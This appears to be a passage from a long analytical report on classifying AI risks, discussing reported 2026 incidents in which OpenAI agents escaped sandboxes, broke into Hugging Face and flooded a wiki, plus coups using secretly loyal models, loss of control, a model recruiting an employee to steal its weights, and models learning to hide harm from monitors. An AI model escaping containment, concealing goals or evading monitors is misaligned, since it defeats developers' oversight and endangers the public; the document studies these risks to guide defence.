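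The answer does affect accountability. A court applying the legal ladder would ask what OpenAI's staff knew and what they should have foreseen. Some of them had seen agents escape onto the internet weeks before the attack, but that doesn't show that they realised the agents might break into another company. The word "misalignment" describes the state of the model, not what the staff knew or should have foreseen. Krueger made a similar complaint about the word "accident".

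### Whether the label delayed disclosure

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The activity went back to mid-May, before the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks and had kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from that attack.

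OpenAI has confirmed part of the story. It acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had chosen not to disclose the episode because the "misalignment" was "similar to the ones we'd shared", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited until after the Reuters story. The claim that it stayed silent for weeks therefore rests on Reuters' reporting.

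OpenAI's stated reason, similarity to earlier cases, suggests that the label affected how it handled disclosure. Similarity is a good reason not to publish a research finding again, but a second break-in should still be reported because its victim needs to know as much as the first did. In a blog post quoted by ITPro, OpenAI admitted that its disclosures of misalignment had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and that it had often waited to combine several cases into one report. It was treating misalignment as something to study. By contrast, it first saw the Hugging Face incident as a security matter, and it went public the day after it made the connection.

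But the two cases differed in other ways. The attack on Hugging Face was far more serious, and the victim had already announced it and gone to the police, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. The wiki was nearly deserted. A company already in trouble over one incident also has a motive for not announcing another, whichever label it uses. The label probably made silence easier to justify, but the cases are too different to establish that it was the cause.

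OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, and on 16 September it published its own, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then decide whether to make it public. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed deadline, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) noted that the attack on Hugging Face would have been one of them. If OpenAI relied on this framework alone, the worst incidents could take the longest to reach the public, so it still needs the faster practices of security reporting.

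Other developers had similar incidents, and some were also slow to report them. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI disclosed cases months afterwards, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. WVIA reported that several of OpenAI's competitors came forward in the days and weeks after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. A case Anthropic disclosed in April is weaker evidence of misalignment. A version of its Mythos model escaped a sandbox and emailed a researcher, but Anthropic had told the model to try to escape (Fortune, 2026). These reports cannot show how common such incidents are, because developers choose which cases to publish.

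European law has gaps in the same places. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either description. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never on the market. A better definition of misalignment would help with the wiki, but the Act would cover the attack on Hugging Face only if lawmakers extended the reporting duty to models that companies use only internally.

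## Other dangers that cross the categories in biology, nuclear strategy and politics

After the Uber crash and the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could examine records of what had happened. AI has not helped to cause a pandemic, nuclear war or coup, so researchers have to work out the possible causes in advance, mostly from scenarios. In biology, they can also test part of the causal chain by experiment.

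### Biology

In a biological disaster, an AI system might supply a design or instructions, a person or robot would carry them out in a laboratory, and a dangerous organism would get out and spread. The person could be a terrorist or a well-meaning scientist. A misaligned AI system with access to laboratory equipment could also start this process. AI evaluators study what the system can contribute, biosafety and biosecurity officers deal with the laboratory, and public health researchers study how diseases spread.

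Evaluations mostly test whether AI could help a malicious novice. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), likewise lists biological risk under misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), describes the largest public trial of such help. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

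The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The target virus was harmless. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent).

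AI may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. They estimated afterwards that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been a slight hindrance or have more than doubled the chance of success.

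The trial was too small to settle the question. Its planners had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues also warned against treating the result as a worst case. The models dated from mid-2025, the participants had only four hours of training in using them, and the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

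Hong and colleagues suggested that experts may benefit more from AI models than novices do. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice such errors or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If experts benefit more, research on accidents matters too, because many experts are scientists who already have legitimate access to dangerous organisms. A trial about accidents would need trained scientists as participants and would count spills, exposures and missed hazards, whereas the Massachusetts trial's main outcomes were completed tasks.

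### Biosafety and biosecurity

Biologists draw a similar distinction between accident and misuse. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) defines biosafety as the containment methods and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their unintentional release. Biosecurity protects biological materials, equipment and information from unauthorised access, loss, theft, misuse or release. A sealed cabinet that keeps a researcher from inhaling a virus is a biosafety measure, and a lock on the freezer where she stores the virus is a biosecurity measure.

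Biosafety and biosecurity do not correspond exactly to accident and misuse. The WHO's definition of biosecurity covers accidental loss and access as well as deliberate theft. The WHO's definition of an accident includes negligence, and an accident can lead to theft or weaponisation. If a careless researcher leaves a freezer unlocked and someone steals a virus from it, the event is an accident, a misuse and a failure of biosecurity.

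WHO also recommends that the same people handle biosafety and biosecurity. One officer may be responsible for both, and a single committee at each institution can oversee them. This suggests that separate terms do not inevitably lead to different people being responsible, although a recommendation does not show what laboratories actually do. The University of Barcelona's *WHO Laboratory Biosecurity Guidance* notes that the guidance also covers AI and other emerging technologies.

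An institution's biosafety committee is therefore the body most likely to oversee the risk of accidents by scientists who use AI. It may be able to judge an experiment without knowing whether a person or a model suggested it. A danger that neither the scientist nor the model recognises is harder to handle. Shah and colleagues gave the example of "mirror life", organisms made from mirror images of natural molecules. They thought an AI system doing research might have created it without understanding the risks if scientists had not already warned about it. They considered harmful inventions one of the two most likely ways an AI system's mistakes could cause severe harm, but left mistakes out of their paper's scope.

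Misaligned systems with access to laboratories probably have the weakest coverage. Shah and colleagues mentioned that AI systems with physical bodies might develop weapons and use them as threats, but proposed only general defences, such as limits on the tools a system can use. A biosafety committee normally reviews a plan and expects the scientist to follow it. It would have no reason to expect that from a system with a record of getting around its instructions, but only the developer may know about that record. Deciding which instruments the system can operate without a person's approval requires knowledge of both the model and the laboratory.

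Measures that act later in the chain of events depend less on who started it. A company that screens DNA orders might stop a suspicious stranger but approve the same order from a respected university. Vaccines and quarantine work equally well against an outbreak that began with a terrorist, a scientist or an AI system.

### Nuclear strategy

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example of a structural risk was AI that finds a rival's hidden nuclear missiles. Nuclear states hide some missiles in submarines or on trucks so that enough would survive an attack for them to retaliate.

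Better detection can greatly increase the chance of finding all of a country's nuclear launchers. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers, and its rival can avoid retaliation only by finding and destroying all of them. If the rival has a 50 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, its chance of finding them all is about one in a million. If AI raises the chance for each launcher to 95 percent, the chance of finding all 20 rises to 36 percent. The danger is even greater if the launchers share a weakness, because a method that finds one may also find the rest.

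In a crisis, the country with the launchers might fire before it lost them. Knowing this, the rival would have more reason to attack early. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in 1960. This can happen even if neither side misuses AI and the software works as its developers intended. It may happen even if the software does not work, because a country that cannot inspect its rival's software may overestimate it and act on that belief.

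The same pressure makes accidents more dangerous. A country could try to protect its launchers by preparing to fire as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Its commanders would then have only minutes to recognize a false alarm. An engineer who studied only the sensor would find an ordinary fault, and might never ask why the country had left so little time to check.

Several professions take an interest in this danger. AI engineers and military intelligence analysts study how well the detection works, nuclear strategists study how governments respond, and arms control scholars study which limits rivals might accept. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held workshops on AI and nuclear war with experts from both fields. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) proposed simulations and war games to study how structural pressures interact with accidents and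 misuse, partly to prepare national security officials.

Public research is probably weakest on how well the detection systems perform. Governments keep this information secret, and may gain from making a rival believe their systems are better or worse than they are. Arms control scholars can describe what would happen if every launcher became visible, but outsiders can hardly tell how close that is.

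In 2024, the leaders of the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment makes it less likely that an AI system will start a war by mistake. It does not relieve the pressure to strike first, because a person can still order an attack on launchers that AI has found. Easing that pressure would take limits on detection or better ways of hiding missiles, perhaps with AI's help. Experts and government officials already work on this danger. No body has authority over both rivals, but the division of AI risk into three categories is not the reason.

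### Seizing power with AI

A coup normally requires many people's help, and any of them may refuse or warn others. If a plot needs 20 officers, each with a 10 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that they all stay silent is about 12 percent. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only two people, the chance rises to 81 percent.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. It assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, far beyond anything available when the paper appeared. A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. He could have systems built to be secretly loyal to him, which would appear to respect the law until they could act for him. He could also reserve the most capable systems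 for himself and have them plan his rise to power. Tom Davidson, who wrote the paper with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, also discussed it in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

A coup plotted inside an AI company shows how the causes combine. Suppose the chief executive replaces his engineers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. An army, afraid of falling behind a foreign rival, then rushes to buy robots that run on these models. The robots pass the army's tests and later carry out the coup.

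The executive's intent makes this a case of misuse, while the army's haste and weak oversight are structural causes. The robots look misaligned to the army but do what the executive had them built to do. Shah and colleagues defined both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent, so their definitions do not clearly cover a plot by the person who runs the developer. Once he has replaced his staff with obedient systems, few people remain who could object, which weakens the reply that the executive is not the whole company.

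Grey and Segerie classified the concentration of power as a systemic risk, their term for a structural one, and described systemic risks as threats "no single actor intended". That description suits a drift toward monopoly better than it suits a coup. They also wrote that most real risks will combine several categories.

Political scientists study why soldiers obey or refuse orders, constitutional lawyers study limits on leaders, and procurement officials decide what an army buys. AI researchers study hidden behaviour, and have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that conceal their goals until they can act on them. The weakest safeguard is probably the inspection of a developer whose own leaders are the suspects. Defences against misuse usually concentrate on customers and thieves. Forethought recommends security that also guards against senior executives, and audits of the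 models, their training data and their training code. But it expects secret loyalties in models to be very hard to find if a company is technically far ahead of its inspectors.

Recommendations for preventing coups also conflict with those for preventing biological misuse. A biosecurity specialist would want to restrict a model's most dangerous abilities to a few trusted users so that it doesn't help terrorists. Forethought warns that leaders could use security as a reason to demand exclusive access, and it recommends sharing advanced capabilities among several independent bodies. A developer could partly satisfy both demands by giving access to courts, legislators and independent auditors but not to the public. A specialist who considered only one of the dangers would probably miss this compromise. The argument about silos is most convincing here, because a sensible remedy for biological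 misuse can make a coup more likely.

Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military systems to stage a coup. The limit on how many systems one person can direct might have to be low, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards.

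Technical alignment work alone would not solve the problem, because a system that reliably follows instructions can also follow a dictator's. If alignment fails, a leader may stage a coup with systems that only pretend to be loyal. Forethought suggests that such a coup might succeed at first, until the systems took power for themselves.

### Three kinds of loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treated it as a separate subject and distinguished active forms, in which an AI system undermines human control, from a passive form, in which people stop exercising that control. Shah and colleagues instead divided loss of control among three of their risk groups, because they expected each part to need different remedies.

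| Kind of loss of control | Invented example | Risk group | Within the paper's scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active and intentional | An extremist instructs an AI system to escape all human supervision | Misuse | Yes |
| Active and unintentional | A system disables its monitors against its developer's wishes | Misalignment | Yes |
| Passive | People hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back | Structural | No |

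The passive form includes gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, government and culture as AI systems take over the work. For example, a tax office might let an AI system assess simple returns, then complicated ones and finally appeals. Each step would be reasonable because the system made fewer errors than the staff. But if the office stopped training assessors, after 20 years nobody there could tell whether the system was applying a new law correctly. Ministers would still have the right to switch it off, but they couldn't collect taxes without it. If the same thing happened in banks, courts and armies, people could lose control of society even though every system did its job well.

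*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a related, "accumulative" route to catastrophe, in which smaller harms such as disinformation, surveillance and economic disruption interact and weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. The usual "decisive" account instead involves a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Gradual disempowerment could happen without any collapse, but responsibility for it is hard to assign for the same reason as in the accumulative account, since no single step looks like a catastrophe.

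Economists study automation, political scientists study the decline of institutions, and AI ethics researchers study many of the smaller harms. Researchers on existential risk have mostly studied sudden catastrophes. Kasirzadeh found a "notable gap" in work on how the smaller harms might lead to an existential one, so the process of accumulation seems to be the least studied part. She described a significant split between the communities that study the two kinds of risk, and suggested that it came partly from their different technical traditions and worldviews. Some researchers do study the connection, including Kasirzadeh herself and Grey and Segerie, whose chapter covers accumulating risks and people's growing dependence on AI.

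Shah and colleagues explicitly excluded passive loss of control from their paper. A developer has little authority over how tax offices or courts use its products, so it could not take responsibility for the whole problem. But this means the paper is not a plan for preventing loss of control in general. A company could follow all of it, keep every model obedient and still sell systems that people come to depend on too much.

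The omission also hides a possible conflict between remedies. Shah and colleagues expected AI systems eventually to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on AI safety, because people alone could not supervise systems more capable than themselves. This may be the best available defence against a misaligned system, but the people who used to do that work may lose the skill to check the results. A team working only on misalignment could count the change as progress, while one studying disempowerment might see it as another step toward dependence on AI. Both would be at least partly right, and the developer would need to know how much human expertise it had to preserve.

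### A misaligned system that recruits a person

The two active forms can also occur together, as in Shah and colleagues' example of the recruited criminal. Suppose a system is trying to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, but cannot get past the company's security. It finds someone with access and a motive, perhaps an employee in debt, and persuades him to copy the weights. He then runs the model somewhere its developer cannot monitor it.

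Alignment researchers study why a system might try to escape, and security specialists study why employees steal. The contact between the system and the employee is probably the least covered. Safeguards against misuse usually look for people seeking dangerous abilities, so they might miss a system that approaches an employee. The early messages might look like ordinary conversation to a monitor that checks for dangerous requests, and the employee might pass every background check because he had no plan to steal anything until the system approached him.

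Shah and colleagues recommended limiting how many people can access a model's weights on their own. If two employees have to approve every copy, an AI system trying to get its weights stolen would have to recruit both of them. The same rule would stop an employee who thought of the theft himself.

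## Whether the risks between the categories are neglected

People call a risk neglected in several different circumstances, and not all of them mean that it lacks an owner. Four conditions are easy to confuse:

| Condition | Possible example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody works on the risk | An AI system that recruits an employee to steal it | Research |
| Many people work on it, but nobody has enough authority | Nuclear rivals that might strike first because AI can find hidden missiles | Laws, treaties or new powers for regulators |
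| Somebody owns it but has no solution | Agents that keep looking for ways out of their developer's sandbox | Better techniques, or a decision not to run the system |
| People have judged it less important | Harm from automation that builds up gradually | Evidence of how serious it is |

A risk has no owner if nobody works on it or if nobody has authority over it. But a risk may well have an owner who hasn't solved it. For example, OpenAI was clearly responsible for its own sandboxes in July 2026, even though it failed to contain the agents inside them.

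People can give a risk low priority because they considered it, not because they overlooked it. Karnofsky explained in 2016 why he expected to give gradual harms less attention. Shah and colleagues set aside mistakes by AI systems because they thought severe harm from mistakes was significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, though they could be wrong.

According to the silo argument, nobody is responsible for risks that span the categories. Supporting that claim requires evidence that work or authority is missing. Researchers have surveyed experts and counted both published risks and recommended measures, but each approach covers only part of what taking responsibility for a risk requires.

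### Who experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 to 163 were eligible to rate each risk.

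For each risk, the experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the survey grouped together, also received a 4 or 5 for most of them. Members of the public who are affected by AI usually received a 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

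The results for other actors are less clear. Saeri and colleagues say in one place that users' responsibility is at most moderate, and in another that it is moderate to high for many risks. They describe the responsibility of companies that supply computing power and data in similarly mixed terms.

Experts agreed most about who was primarily responsible and less about who was moderately responsible. This disagreement is largely about values, so more data would not settle much of it. On the risk of discrimination, one expert compared AI to a knife and argued that users can be more responsible than the manufacturer. Another replied that cloud providers decide which bias-detection tools are available and at what price. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back along the chain of causes, but people who do so can still disagree about who in the chain should be held responsible for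 the harm.

These ratings are evidence against a simple version of the argument about silos, because experts usually named somebody who should deal with a risk. But they tended to name both developers and governments, and each might wait for the other to act. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which so many actors share a responsibility that none of them holds it. They add that competition could weaken both developers and governments, because it gives developers a reason to take fewer precautions and to press for weaker rules.

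The survey cannot show who is in charge of managing a risk today. Its definition of responsibility combined an actor's obligation to act, its skills and resources, and its part in causing the harm, and experts gave one rating for all three. A regulator that ought to act but employs no engineers could therefore get the same rating as one with a large technical staff. The definition also left out legal authority, so a rating of 5 for governments does not mean that any government can block the release of a dangerous model.

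### How serious experts think these dangers are

At least two of the 24 risks cross the categories by definition. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as hacking or deception, that could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or technical failure. "Competitive dynamics" are races that make developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems. Both had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest on the list.

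Experts estimated that, if companies and governments took no extra measures, dangerous capabilities would have a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates may be too high, since some experts nominated themselves and all rated dangers in their own fields. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030.

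The ranking matters more here than the exact figures, and it suggests that these experts did not consider cross-category risks minor. The ranking is rough because different experts rated different risks. But all of them could also choose three top concerns from the full list, and 21.6 percent chose dangerous capabilities, making it one of the five most common choices.

The experts then assumed that companies and governments would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, to about 7 percent, and their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to about 12 percent. The experts may have thought that competition remains dangerous mainly because nobody applies existing measures, while dangerous capabilities are closer to a problem without a solution. This is only weak evidence, since each expert had to imagine what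 the efforts would be.

### What published lists of risks include

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published documents and asked three questions about the cause of each. They could answer these questions for 1,480 risks. Most of the others came with too little information or did not meet the paper's definition of a risk.

| Question | Answers |
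|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | AI 42%, people 38%, other 20% |
| Is the harm an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Yes (intentional) 35%, no (unintentional) 35%, other 30% |
| When does it arise? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

The two most common combinations resemble the older categories. In 18 percent of the coded risks, people intentionally cause harm with a deployed system, which is roughly misuse. In 14 percent, a deployed AI system causes harm unintentionally, which is roughly an accident. The scheme has no separate option for incentives, so coders have to record a structural cause as a human decision or as "other".

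Slattery and colleagues used the label "other" when people and AI caused a risk together, and also when a document left the cause unclear, so it is not a count of cross-category risks. Documents traced at most about a fifth of the coded risks to people and AI together, and the true share is probably smaller. Slattery and colleagues also observed that the documents rarely explained how human decisions and AI behaviour interact, which is some of the best evidence that people who write about AI risk neglect combined causes.

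A second scheme sorts risks by the type of harm, using the same 24 groups as the expert survey. The groups overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could count as both misinformation and misuse. But the coders put each risk only in the most relevant group, so the counts cannot show which risks belong in two.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that a real event can fall outside the common combinations. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model pursuing a goal, so the attack would probably count as a risk that AI causes intentionally before deployment. Fewer than 2 percent of the coded risks have that combination. The 74 documents, all written before the attack, apparently gave little space to a kind of danger that soon occurred.

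But a risk can get little space in such documents and still attract researchers. Only 7 percent of the documents covered the risks that arise when several AI systems interact, as the agents did in July 2026. In the expert survey, 109 of the 272 participants (40 percent) claimed expertise in those risks. The participants judged their own expertise, which doesn't prove that they had worked on the subject. Still, it would probably seem neglected to someone who counted documents but not to someone who counted experts.

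The repository's figures are also approximate. One person coded each risk, with discussion among the team where it seemed necessary, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way.

### Which measures are common and which are rare

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) found 831 mitigations in 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025 by governments, standards bodies and research organisations. The table shows some of the most and least common types.

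| Type of measure | Measures | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Monitoring after deployment | 50 | 9 |
| Incident reporting | 30 | 11 |
| Whistleblower protection | 10 | 7 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 5 |
| Release in stages | 8 | 5 |
| Protection against conflicts of interest | 8 | 3 |

The documents contained much more on finding dangers than on helping people act when profits are at stake. Protections against conflicts of interest are meant to let a company's leaders put safety before profit, and whistleblower protections help staff who believe the leaders have not done so. Both are relevant to careless deployment under competition, which tests alone do not prevent. The documents partly addressed this problem through another 31 measures that set rules for decisions about developing and releasing models.

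The counts are weak evidence of how much work people do on each type of measure. Only nine measures concern model alignment, although misalignment has been a central subject of AI safety research for a decade. The counts also depend on how finely each document divides its advice. Two documents, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and one from the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 measures, or 45 percent. Saeri and colleagues warned that a type's frequency does not necessarily reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it.

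Four of the 13 documents did not link their measures to particular risks. The review also did not assess whether the measures work, what they cost or how they affect one another. A regulator could learn from the review that monitoring is often recommended, but not whether monitoring would detect an AI system persuading an employee to steal it.

### What developers' own frameworks cover

AI developers publish frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do about them. Slattery and colleagues suggested that these frameworks may address relatively few risks, citing versions that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so the criticism may no longer apply to it. A developer may cover few risks because it chose to concentrate on the worst harms.

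In 2025, Google DeepMind treated misuse and misalignment separately. According to Shah and colleagues, the company used its Frontier Safety Framework to put its strategy against misuse into practice. It tested whether a model was capable of causing severe harm and, if so, protected the model against theft and restricted its use. Its strategy against misalignment started instead with the problem of supervising a model well enough to train it properly.

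This separation need not leave a gap in testing. A model that is good at hacking could help a criminal or break out of its own sandbox, so a single test of its hacking ability can reveal both dangers. A gap is more likely in the measures taken in response to the results. For example, OpenAI's filters against high-risk cyber activity were off during the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

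### The case for dividing the work

Specialists can study a danger in more depth if they do not have to study every danger. The researchers who tested whether AI helps novices in biology needed a laboratory and knowledge of how viruses grow. The people who reviewed the training of OpenAI's agents needed to understand how training changes behaviour, and few people could do both jobs well.

Shah and colleagues said that their division of risks was "not a categorization", because the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". When a danger belongs to more than one area, they expected the main defence to combine the measures from each.

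The number of possible combinations supports this approach. The 24 risks in the expert survey form 276 possible pairs and 2,024 possible groups of three. No government or company could give every combination its own team, so most will have to rely on measures that specialists developed for the individual risks. The survey also argues for measures built into a model, because a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so one safeguard may reduce several dangers.

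Shah and colleagues left much of the work on structural risks to others. They thought each risk often needs its own approach and many need new norms or institutions, which a developer can hardly create alone. They still expected technical work to help. For example, if developers learn to train a model to meet any chosen standard, regulators can require standards that are hard to write as precise rules.

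This division of labour matches the experts' view that developers and governments bear the most responsibility. It fails if governments do not do their part, however good the developers' technical work is. The problem would then be a lack of authority or political will more than a lack of contact between specialists.

### When measures reinforce each other

Shah and colleagues' expectation works well for monitoring. Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to break into one company, and the agent also breaks into a second company he never mentioned, because that makes the job easier. The first break-in is misuse, and the second is both misuse and misalignment. A misuse monitor checks what the criminal asks for, and a misalignment monitor checks what the agent does. An alarm from either could stop the whole operation.

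Suppose the misuse monitor misses 20 percent of such cases and the misalignment monitor misses 30 percent. If their failures are independent, both miss only 6 percent. But if they tend to miss the same cases, perhaps because both rely on the same underlying model, they could both miss as many as 20 percent, in which case the misalignment monitor would catch nothing the misuse monitor missed.

Two teams that each tested only their own monitor would not know which figure was right. Someone has to test the monitors together on the same cases. Shah and colleagues similarly recommend, for misuse, that the people who attack the defences in tests work separately from those who build them, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. Combining the measures is therefore a good plan here, provided one team is responsible for checking the combination.

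### When measures conflict

The same alarms can cause a conflict if a developer also uses them for training. A misuse specialist can use a conversation that sets off an alarm to help teach the model to refuse similar requests. But Shah and colleagues caution that if a monitor for misalignment also guides training, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

Suppose a model takes 100 harmful actions a week and the monitor catches 90 of them. The developer trains the model to avoid setting off the monitor, and alarms fall to nine a week. The model may now take only ten harmful actions, of which the monitor still catches 90 percent, or it may still take 100 and have learned to hide 91 of them. Both cases produce nine alarms, so a team that judged its success by the fall in alarms could not tell a safer model from a more deceptive one.

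Combining the two specialists' preferred measures would make this problem worse. A developer could instead train on one monitor's alarms and keep a second monitor out of training, to check whether the behaviour had really changed. This check would be less reliable if both monitors detected similar signs, because a model that learned to evade the first might also evade the second. The misuse team would also have to leave some useful alarms out of its training data, which it has little reason to do unless someone responsible for both risks can insist on it.

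## Proposals to reconnect the categories and the experts

A developer could settle the conflict over training by putting one person in charge of both misuse and misalignment. Researchers and officials have also proposed broader reforms that would classify the risks differently, have safety and security specialists work together, or change what companies and public bodies must do.

### Sorting harms by who was accountable

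Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classified large-scale harms from AI by whose actions led to them. The two Berkeley computer scientists adapted fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and divide its possible causes into branches that leave nothing out. Their tree has five yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
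| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | "Bigger than expected" |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | "Worse than expected" |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Willful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization |

If the answer to every question in the tree is yes, the harm is state weaponization. Any large-scale harm therefore has a place in the tree, but Critch and Russell pointed out that this alone does not make a classification useful. Sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case.

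Willful indifference covers developers who expect serious harm as a side effect and go ahead for profit or influence. Krueger had complained that such people fit neither accident nor misuse. In the invented hospital case, the harm would be large enough for the tree to cover if the company had sold its dosing system to every hospital in a large country. If nobody could have foreseen the flaw, or the managers negligently missed it, the deaths would be "worse than expected". If the managers knew about the overdoses and released the update anyway, the deaths would come under willful indifference. The line between these two categories falls in roughly the same place as the *Model Penal Code*'s default rule, between negligence and recklessness. A regulator could use it to identify companies for which better testing would not be enough.

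Critch and Russell illustrated indifference with an invented company. Its software learns to attract users by getting them to cause problems for one another that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain, and one of them arranges an outside audit. The auditors find no conclusive evidence because nobody can interpret the software, and no law requires the company to make it interpretable. To prevent this, engineers would have to develop software that auditors can understand, and legislators would have to make companies use it.

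The tree is hard to apply when knowledge is scattered across an organization, as it was at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. Whether OpenAI expected a substantial risk depends on whose knowledge counts, and an investigator would need access to internal records to find out.

Critch and Russell also assign each harm only one type. They put the Flash Crash under diffusion of responsibility, which leaves out Sarao's spoofing. In the hypothetical race between two developers, an accident caused by the hasty winner would probably count as willful indifference, because one company built the system. The classification would then omit the rival whose haste put pressure on the winner.

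Critch and Russell proposed much larger changes to address harms that no single group is accountable for. They imagined automated companies that trade with one another until they no longer need people as workers or customers, and then use up resources that people need to survive. An audit of any one company might find nothing wrong. Critch and Russell concluded that some institution would eventually have to monitor how computing and communications systems interact worldwide. They thought its staff would need a new discipline combining control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. Such an institution might notice a gradual loss of control that no tax office or court could detect alone. But it would also know a great deal about everyone's computing, which could help a leader who wanted to seize power.

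### Following a danger from cause to harm

Another approach is to trace how one cause leads to the next. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) starts with four categories of risk, each with a different kind of cause: malicious use (intentional), AI races (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the AI system). It puts a company's poor safety practices and an AI system that escapes control in separate categories, although many people would call both accidents.

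Hendrycks and colleagues described links between the categories. In one example, an AI race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone uses it to do harm.

An example with invented numbers shows why the whole pathway matters. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that competition leads the company to cut its security budget. The chance of a leak is 20 percent if it does and 4 percent if it doesn't, so the overall chance of a leak is 12 percent. If a quarter of leaks lead to a serious attack, the chance of a serious attack is 3 percent.

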